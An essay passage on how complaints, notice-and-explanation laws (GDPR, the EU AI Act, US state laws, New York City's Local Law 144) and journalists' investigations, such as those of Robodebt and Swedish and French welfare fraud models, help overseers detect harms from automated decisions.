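That method depends on how good the predictions are. Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg (2024) avoid this problem in *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing*. A lack of reports doesn't show that no trees have fallen, but once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is down, and the speed at which other people report the same tree shows how readily that neighborhood reports problems. They applied this method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and 900,000 in Chicago. Some New York neighborhoods reported similar problems about three times as fast as others, and reporting was generally faster where residents were richer and better educated.

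Suppose that 100 trees fall in each of two neighborhoods. Residents report each tree an average of 0.3 times a day in the first neighborhood and 0.1 times a day in the second. If reports follow a Poisson distribution, the chance that someone reports a given tree within five days is 1 − e⁻¹·⁵, or 78 percent, in the first neighborhood and 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵, or 39 percent, in the second. A city that assigns crews in proportion to the number of trees reported will send two thirds of them to the first neighborhood. The crews will find a fallen tree at almost every address they visit, so their findings won't show that the second neighborhood needs just as many crews.

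An overseer of AI-driven decisions could make the same mistake by investigating the lender or benefits office with the most complaints. If one lender's customers are mostly lawyers and another's are mostly recent immigrants, the lender with fewer complaints may be treating people worse. The statistical remedy of counting duplicate reports is also harder to apply, because dozens of people can walk past the same fallen tree, but usually only the applicant sees her own rejection. The overseer needs other evidence of how many decisions were wrongful, as Kontokosta and his colleagues had for heating.

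### When the overseer hears and does nothing

Even when a complaint reaches the right office, acting on it takes work that legislators often have little to gain from doing. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, argue that lobbyists make this work easier by giving sympathetic legislators expertise and labor, such as the research needed to question officials. In interviews with lobbyists about a 1997 dispute over American air quality rules, they found that this help made friendly legislators more likely to intervene. Both business and public interest groups used it successfully, but business groups had an advantage that their campaign contributions did not explain. The study covers a single dispute between well-organized sides, whereas people wronged by an automated system usually have no lobbyist.

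Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear case of an automated system that continued for years after people raised the alarm. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The system used data matching and simple division rather than machine learning.

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what someone earned over a year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. This works for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits have irregular incomes.

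Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income. The scheme averages the A$26,000 over the whole year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight. Suppose also, to simplify the rules, that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. She then appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and the government tells her to repay A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

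Before the scheme, officials checked such mismatches by hand, often by contacting the employer. The scheme instead left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Automation also raised the number of these reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*.

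Many of these people complained. By January 2017 newspapers were publishing many of their stories, and volunteers were collecting more on a website called #NotMyDebt. In March, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average was not enough to prove a debt. In June, a Senate committee recommended that the government suspend the scheme. In 2020 the Guardian reported on court documents that listed 76 tribunal rulings against debts based on averaging.

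The tribunal upheld the complaints, but its rulings did not stop the scheme because it had the power to decide only the case in front of it. It did not publish its first-level decisions in welfare cases, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them. The government could have appealed to a higher level, which did publish its decisions, but it accepted its losses, recalculated those debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. There were 76 rulings among 433,000 people, or about one for every 5,700.

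The ministers who did have that power had counted on the scheme to save money. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet left this out. The commission also found that two government departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme. His April 2017 report criticized how the government treated recipients but did not challenge the legality of averaging, and the government cited the report to defend the scheme.

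Complaining in public carried a further risk. The commission found that the human services minister had abused his power by trying to discourage criticism with information about recipients who had spoken to the press. He rejected the finding.

Two lawsuits in the Federal Court, where a ruling would be public and hard to ignore, ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the first in February 2019 for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The government reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid brought the second for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In November 2019, almost three years after the first wave of complaints, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

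The royal commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government promised in 2020 to refund about A$721 million. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, more than eight years after Carney's first ruling, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

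### Whether AI makes complaining easier

AI may also help people question decisions made by AI. Caputo expects general-purpose AI to let the public "interrogate large records at much lower marginal cost." A patient can already give a chatbot her insurer's letter, ask what it means and have it draft an appeal. This makes it easier to learn the rules and write the letter, and may make appealing less intimidating. Nonprofits and companies, such as Counterforce Health and Claimable, offer tools specifically for appealing insurance refusals. The tools' makers advertise high success rates, but their users chose which refusals to appeal, so these rates, like the insurers' own, may not apply to refusals in general.

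People have begun to use AI to write complaints. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analyzed 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that handles complaints about banks and lenders. They estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18 percent of the text. Use was slightly higher in areas with less education, which is encouraging because people in such areas tend to submit too few complaints. The estimate is based on patterns in word choice, which can't reliably show whether AI helped write a particular complaint.

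AI may also make complaints more effective. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim, in *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment*, found that complaints to the same agency were more likely to win some relief from the company if AI had probably helped to write them. This could be because people who use AI differ from those who don't, but participants in the researchers' experiments also responded more favorably to complaints that AI had edited.

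It is less clear whether AI has increased the number of people who complain. The agency received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023, but most were about credit reports, and credit-repair businesses also generate complaints of that kind. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that patients and doctors appealed barely changed, from 11.7 percent in 2023 to 11.5 percent in 2024, although chatbots were widely available in both years. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but the insurers' newly published figures for 2025 leave out the number of appeals, so they don't show whether more people are appealing.

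A flood of complaints could also leave an overseer worse informed, as the models of crying wolf suggest. Suppose a regulator can investigate 1,000 complaints a year and picks them at random. If it receives 2,000, of which 40 percent are justified, it will find about 400 real problems. If AI raises the number to 10,000 and the justified share falls to 15 percent, the regulator will find only about 150, even though the number of justified complaints has risen from 800 to 1,500. It would need a better way to choose, perhaps with AI's help, or it could look for patterns across all 10,000 complaints instead of investigating them one by one.

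Something similar happened to curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. Its developers paid outsiders to report security flaws. In January 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that more than 15 percent of reports had once described real flaws, but fewer than 5 percent did in 2025, as people submitted plausible reports that AI had invented. He stopped the payments. But a few months earlier, a researcher who used AI tools and knew how to check their results had sent the developers a long list of possible defects, which led to about 50 fixes.

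## Laws that require notice and explanation

A chatbot can help a patient contest her insurer's refusal only if she knows about it and has some idea why it happened. Several laws are meant to provide this information. A duty to disclose that software is involved helps people notice the decision, and a duty to give reasons helps them judge whether it was wrong. Some laws also give people a right to human review or somewhere to send a complaint.

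Notice can greatly raise the complaint rate if people read it. In the earlier example, only 5 percent of wronged people noticed a decision, and the complaint rate was 0.05 percent. A notice that informed everyone would raise the rate twentyfold, to 1 percent, but if only one in ten of the people who had been unaware read it, the rate would rise to about 0.15 percent.

### Automated decisions under European law

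Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organizations that make certain automated decisions about people to tell them so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". This duty appears in Article 13 for data that the person supplied and in Article 14 for data from elsewhere. Article 15 also lets people ask for this information, including after a decision has gone against them.

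Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that the person has explicitly consented to, that a contract requires, or that a law authorizes. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because many decisions pass through two organizations. SCHUFA, a private German company, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known in court papers as OQ after receiving a poor score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the company outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state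 of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to court.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the CJEU relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned that people would otherwise lose their right to an explanation, because the lender might not know how the score worked and the credit agency SCHUFA, which did, would have no duty to explain it.

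The ruling also gave regulators more room to enforce Article 22 without waiting for a complaint. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court treated the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

A second case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the check, but it was unclear what Dun & Bradstreet had to do to comply.

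The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. On its own, such a counterfactual explanation can leave a wrong entry in her file unnoticed. She is more likely to spot one if she also learns which data the company used.

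The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court answered that a regulator or court can examine the disputed information in private and decide how much the customer may see. This lets someone other than the company check the secrecy claim. But the customer first has to ask for the information, be refused and persist, which few people would do over a €10 phone contract.

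### The AI Act and the postponed duties

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers many systems that only assist a human. It has special rules for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Three of its provisions would help people complain:

- Article 26(11) requires organizations that use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to inform those people.
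- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision seriously affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the authority that supervises the market.

The duty to inform people does not yet apply. In May 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed on a package of amendments to the Act, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The package entered into force on July 27. The new dates for high-risk duties are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

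Articles 85 and 86 fall outside the chapter on high-risk systems and were due to apply from August 2, 2026, under the Act's original timetable. People can already use Article 85 to complain about breaches of rules in force, such as the Act's bans on certain uses of AI. Article 86 is likely to be of little use before December 2027 because it applies only to systems that count as high-risk. For now, European job applicants must rely mainly on the GDPR, and they may get no notice if a recruiter plays a real part in the decision.

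Even when the duties apply, they will do little about some losses that people don't notice. The Act lists targeted job advertising among its high-risk hiring uses, but an employer can hardly notify a woman that she wasn't shown its ad if the ad was its only way of reaching her.

The GDPR could also change, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and narrow organizations' duty to inform people. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) raised a similar objection to the Article 22 change. A later draft circulated among the member states left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. By June 2026 the GDPR proposals had fallen well behind the AI Act package, and Article 22 still applied in its original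 form.

### American laws on credit, prices and consequential decisions

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an application to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the federal rules, a lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender's file overstates her debts and the letter lists them as a reason, she knows to check them.

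A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a letter naming the factors that counted against them, whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender can't avoid this duty by having an employee approve the model's recommendations. However, the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, and the letter won't show how the lender treated other applicants. People who never saw the offer don't get a letter.

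From January 1, 2027, California's newer rules require many businesses to notify people before using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Businesses must also explain particular decisions on request. The rules apply only if the technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't cover decisions in which a person understands the output, also considers other information and has the authority to decide differently.

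Colorado's law covers more of the decisions that humans and software make together. The state's 2024 law on high-risk AI required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' effects. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the state replaced that law in May 2026 with one focused on transparency and consumer rights, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Colorado thus shifted from requiring companies to look for problems to giving affected people information they can act on.

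Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The organization using the system must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask what kinds of data the system used, correct factual errors and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable."

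A rejected applicant in Colorado should therefore get information that most applicants don't get now. But the law does not entitle her to have a prediction or score corrected, so she can challenge a wrong debt figure but not the model's prediction that people with her debts rarely repay. The law also excludes advertising, search and technologies used for fraud prevention, so it might not cover a fraud-detection system like Michigan's or the software that selects who sees a job ad. Health insurers are largely exempt, and patients may get only a general notice that their insurer uses advanced technologies.

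Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and he must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. The legislature allotted $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. If the notices led to thousands of complaints, such a small staff could investigate few of them.

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires businesses to label prices that an algorithm sets using a customer's personal data. The label must read: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A shopper who sees it learns that someone else may be paying a different price, but not whether hers is higher or lower. Instacart said its price experiments assigned customers to prices at random, without using personal data. If so, the label wouldn't have appeared on those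 prices.

| Law | What triggers the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | A decision based solely on automated processing, including a score on which a lender strongly relies | Since 2018 |
| AI Act, duty to inform | A high-risk system that makes decisions about people or helps make them | From December 2, 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit, however the lender decided | Since the 1970s |
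| California's rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | From January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado's law | Output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | From January 1, 2027, unless delayed |
| New York State's pricing law | A price that an algorithm sets using personal data | Since November 2025 |

### New York City's test of notice

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have the tool independently audited every year and publish the results. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

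The notice helps an applicant find out that an employer is using software to assess her. The audit should help reveal discrimination that no single rejection could show. It compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. American regulators and employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

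For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these disclosures as a job seeker would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified what the students found and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

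The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices only to people who applied. An employer could also decide that its tool fell outside the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer owed one.

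Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market fell below that level, and some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and 40 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 12 of the other 60 employers publish their audits and none of the 40 do, the public will see only favorable audits.

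An employer with a bad audit may be financially safer breaking the city's law than publishing the results, which rejected applicants could use as evidence against it. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit can cost much more.

Even a published audit can hide discrimination if it merges data from different jobs or employers. Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's sample calculation appears to merge different jobs and employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the tool selects 40 men and 20 women, and for the second it selects 20 men and 40 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but in the merged data the tool selects 60 of each, so the ratio is 1.

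### No complaints and many potential violations

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, a spokesperson said the department had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

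Part of the reason is that an applicant who gets no notice can't complain about its absence unless she already knows about the software. She would also need to know how much the employer relied on it, since this determines whether the law applies. Employers that publish something may be the most likely to draw complaints, because they at least confirm that they use a tool.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were potential violations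 of the audit and notice rules, so they don't show that the tools wrongly rejected anyone.

The department's reviews were small-scale police-patrol oversight, and they missed most of what the state's auditors found. According to a newsletter from the comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Applicants faced much the same problem.

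The auditors also criticized how the department handled complaints. They tested the city's 311 line by calling about hiring software. N'dure's guide for employers lists a 75 percent figure for these test calls among the audit's unflattering findings. If a complaint line handles such calls badly, complaints can be lost even when applicants have noticed a violation.

The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If it does, employers can expect more active enforcement. The city council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees but does not widen the duty to notify applicants.

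The city has a similar problem with its own software. A state audit in August 2026 found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State New York (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or that they are using more tools.

Other places are still adopting notice laws. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice of certain uses of AI in employment decisions.

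### Humans in the loop and notices nobody reads

Local Law 144 applies if a tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. If an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40 percent and the interview and work experience 30 percent each, the law applies. If another employer using the same tool gives all three factors equal weight, the law does not apply, although the score can still easily decide who gets the job. An applicant can't see the weights and probably can't prove what they were.

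An exemption for human involvement makes some sense, because a careful recruiter can catch a model's mistakes. It may also encourage employers to rely less on software. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. But the exemption gives employers a reason to overstate their recruiters' independence. The UK's data protection regulator found that some employers sincerely overestimate their recruiters' role.

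Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns a job seeker's data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Colorado's test is a compromise, since it excludes trivial uses but does not require the software to outweigh everything else. A lender must send a refused applicant a letter giving the reasons, however much or little the software influenced the decision.

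A broader law produces more notices, and people may pay less attention to each one. Colorado lets an organization meet its duty to notify people in advance with a prominent public notice, such as a link near where people apply. An employer could put the same sentence on every job page, and applicants would soon learn to ignore it. An applicant who did read it would not learn whether the software had affected her rejection. The explanation she should receive within 30 days of an adverse decision is more useful, because it arrives when she has a reason to read it and concerns her own case.

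The New York notices were hard even to find. Students often failed to find the documents within half an hour, despite clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Some disclosures were at the bottom of a web page, and others were among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were. The students had training and extra credit, so an applicant with many other forms to fill in would probably give up sooner.

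An applicant who found an audit would still have trouble using it, because none of the reports explained enough to help her decide whether to apply. The law doesn't require employers to publish figures on whether human recruiters would treat her better. It also doesn't require them to offer her a human assessment, though another law might. If an employer doesn't offer one, she can avoid the tool only by not applying.

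### Notices for lawyers, journalists and regulators

Defenders of these laws reply that a notice can be useful even if most applicants never read it. If a company assesses 100,000 applicants and only one in a thousand reads the notice carefully, that is still 100 people, and one of them may be a lawyer or know a journalist. A lawyer who finds an audit with a poor impact ratio can look for clients, and a regulator can ask the employer for its records. Lawyers and regulators can also compare many employers, which a single applicant has little reason to do.

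One persistent person can obtain a ruling that applies throughout the EU. The Austrian phone customer's dispute over €10 a month led to a ruling on what organizations must explain, and OQ's complaint led to one on credit scores. Both cases took years, and neither person could have brought their case without knowing that a company had refused them something.

Disclosure may also change what employers do before anyone complains. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to improve hiring by forcing employers to measure their tools' results, discuss what the tools do and consider whether they need them. An employer that sees a bad impact ratio could replace the tool without publishing the audit. Hiring can improve this way even if applicants read none of the disclosures, as long as employers carry out the audit.

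In New York, however, researchers with 155 helpers could not work out which employers were breaking the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so anyone who wants to compare employers must search each one's website. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers publish their audits in the same format in one place. They also want the law to leave employers less discretion over whether it applies to them, so that a missing audit would be evidence of a violation. A journalist could then compare a list of employers that use automated hiring tools with the list of published audits, and report employers with no audit to the city without first finding a rejected applicant.

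## Alarms raised by outsiders, employees and operators

People affected by an AI's decision may not need to notice a harm themselves if someone else notices and reports it. A journalist who reports a missing audit, for example, raises an alarm about a loss she has not suffered. Journalists and researchers can gather more cases than any applicant can, employees can see how a system works from the inside, and the companies and agencies that operate it hold the records. But they will help an overseer only if they can see the harm and have enough reason to report it.

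### A fraud model in Sweden

Sweden pays a benefit to parents who miss work to care for a sick child. In 2013 its Social Insurance Agency introduced a machine-learning system that scored benefit applicants and automatically triggered investigations of those with high enough scores, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. A parent under investigation could not tell how many similar applicants the agency had not investigated.

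Reporters from the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) spent three years investigating how Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used algorithms to flag people for fraud investigations. Starting in October 2021, Lighthouse Reports sent the agency dozens of freedom-of-information requests and went to court twice. The agency rejected nearly all the requests, arguing that the answers would help fraudsters avoid detection. As a test, the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it called those confidential too.

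They eventually got data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The inspectorate had examined the model in 2018 and still had the data. It had concluded that the model did not treat people equally, a conclusion the agency rejected. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were a random sample.

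The test needed the random sample to show how often people in each group made mistakes, whatever their scores. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. It was nearly 2.5 times as likely to select people with a foreign background as people with a Swedish one. Among applicants who had made no mistakes, it wrongly flagged women 1.7 times as often as men, and people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as others.

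On another measure, the model looked fairer to people with a foreign background, because its flags were right more often for them than for people with a Swedish background. Both results can be true at once. Suppose 1,000 people from the north of a country and 1,000 from the south apply for a benefit, and 200 northerners and 100 southerners make mistakes. A model flags 100 northerners and 40 southerners, and half of the flagged people in each region have made a mistake. The agency can truthfully say that the model's flags are equally reliable in both regions. But the model has flagged 50 of the 800 blameless northerners, or 6.3 percent, and only 20 of the 900 blameless southerners, or 2.2 percent, so a blameless northerner is nearly three times as likely to face an investigation.

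This defense of the agency does not apply to women, because they made no more mistakes than men and the model's flags were slightly less reliable for them.

The agency had also designed its own fairness test, which the model would have passed. The first step compares a group's share of the people the model flags with its share of the random sample. The group fails if the first share is double or half the second, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. If women were half of the random sample, they could make up almost 80 percent of the people flagged and the agency would see no need to look further.

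The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis. It replied that wrongly selecting people from some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always made the final decision. But an investigation can be a burden even if it finds nothing.

In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority (IMY) opened a case, partly because of the Lighthouse Reports article, according to its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). In September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to check whether the model complied with the EU's new AI rules, and that it had no plans to bring the model back because employers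 now supplied data on absences.

The timing suggests that the alarm hastened the model's end. An official inspectorate had reached a similar conclusion seven years earlier, without that effect. But parents whom the agency had wrongly investigated got no ruling they could rely on, and other agencies did not learn whether they could lawfully use a similar model. The data were also seven years old when the reporters published them. Without the code or the list of inputs, the reporters could not explain why the model favored some groups. Because of how the inspectorate had separated the data, they also could not check whether women with a foreign background fared worst of all.

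### Claimants and technicians in France

France's family benefits authority, Cnaf, calculates more than 13 million risk scores a month from data on over 32 million people, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026). The people affected were the first to notice a problem. Around 2022, groups of claimants told the organization about an algorithm that always seemed to pick the same people for checks, especially those on the minimum income benefit. La Quadrature's legal officer, Bastien Le Querrec, recalled in an interview for Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that these reports were vague. The claimants could describe a pattern but not prove it. His organization had the technical knowledge to investigate, and soon confirmed through academic research and Cnaf's own website that the algorithm existed.

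Cnaf refused to release the source code, again citing fraud. A commission that advises on access to official documents decided that Cnaf could keep the current version secret but had to release older ones. In 2023 Cnaf handed over versions from 2011 and 2014, with some criteria blacked out. La Quadrature du Net ran simulations with the code and found that a household's score rose as signs of hardship accumulated.

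In October 2024, 15 organizations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the algorithm used by the CAF, the French family benefits agency. Ten more joined in January 2026, and the coalition then expected a hearing that spring. The French ombudsman told the court that there appeared to be grounds to presume indirect discrimination, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*.

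Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that Cnaf published the code of a new model in January 2026 but not the data used to build it. The new model still gives higher scores to households on the minimum income benefit. Cnaf says this is because the benefit depends on income that people declare every three months, which makes errors more common. That is plausible, and a system designed to find overpayments will concentrate on the benefits where they occur most. Access to the code can't settle whether this justifies checking poorer people more often, which is a legal and political question.

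### Why so few people investigate

Outsiders discovered a good deal in both countries, but investigations are expensive and hard to fund. Suppose a newsroom spends $500,000 on an investigation, which leads an agency to correct a model that was costing 200,000 people $50 each. The public gains $10 million, but if the newsroom earns $100,000 in subscriptions and donations, it loses $400,000. As with complaints about small losses, the people who benefit have little reason to pay, and rival newspapers can repeat the findings the next morning. Charities cover part of the shortfall, but many investigations that would be worth their cost probably never begin.

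An agency can make it even harder for outsiders to raise an alarm by refusing their requests for information. Currie and Spring (2025) studied freedom-of-information requests about the algorithms that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses to detect fraud and error. According to a summary in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, people who accepted the department's standard refusals saw different information from those who took the matter to the information regulator.

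The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's internal analysis of a model that checks requests for advance payments. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly, *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). A parliamentary committee used the charity's evidence, and the department committed to publishing its analyses of bias, according to the Public Law Project. The department still considers the model a reasonable and proportionate control. The IMA, a watchdog for citizens' rights, also looked into reports of discrimination by nationality and closed its file in August 2026 with "No further action" (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

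These cases all concern public benefits because journalists generally can't use freedom-of-information laws to request a private lender's code. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe how companies have responded to people who study them without permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its ads, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups.

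Companies could pay for audits of their own AI, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. They suggest that a regulator could choose AI auditors, or that a central fund could pay them. A central fund would also help with the funding problem, because the public would pay for audits that benefit it.

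### From scattered reports to an incident system

Someone also has to decide what to investigate. According to Raji and colleagues, people currently discover harms from AI ad hoc, and only when those harms reach social media or the press. Organizations rarely disclose which algorithms they use, so regulators struggle to find the systems they should examine. Communities that suspect a problem often lack evidence of it or the technical vocabulary to describe it. The claimants in France found an organization that could provide these, but others may not.

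Raji and colleagues see possible benefits in a national incident reporting system where anyone could file a complaint about an algorithm. The US Food and Drug Administration already collects reports of harm from drugs and medical devices and looks more closely at products that attract repeated complaints. An AI regulator could do the same for AI systems, and could offer contracts or rewards to outside auditors who examine the ones that attract repeated complaints.

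A shared complaints database would be most useful for revealing that separate complaints have a common cause. Suppose 200 employers use the same faulty hiring model, and one rejected applicant complains to each employer. Each employer would know of only one complaint, but if all 200 went into a database that recorded the supplier's name, the regulator could see that they concerned the same product. Either the applicants would need to know who the supplier was, or the regulator would need to find out from the employers.

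There is some evidence that complaints can direct inspectors to real problems. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. They propose that a regulator seek out reports from minorities and adjust for communities that complain less. They also observe that reports work best when the people making them have good information. For example, employers know exactly what they paid their workers, and workers whose employers report their wages to the tax authority are much more likely to declare their income correctly. The people with such good information about an AI system usually work for the company that built it or the organization that uses it.

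### What employees know

Outsiders can show that a model flags more women than men, but they can rarely find out why managers allowed it. An employee may know that the company chose a cut-off score to save money, that managers ignored a problem found in an internal test, or that the staff who supposedly review the model's recommendations approve them in seconds. She may also have documents that let an overseer verify what she says.

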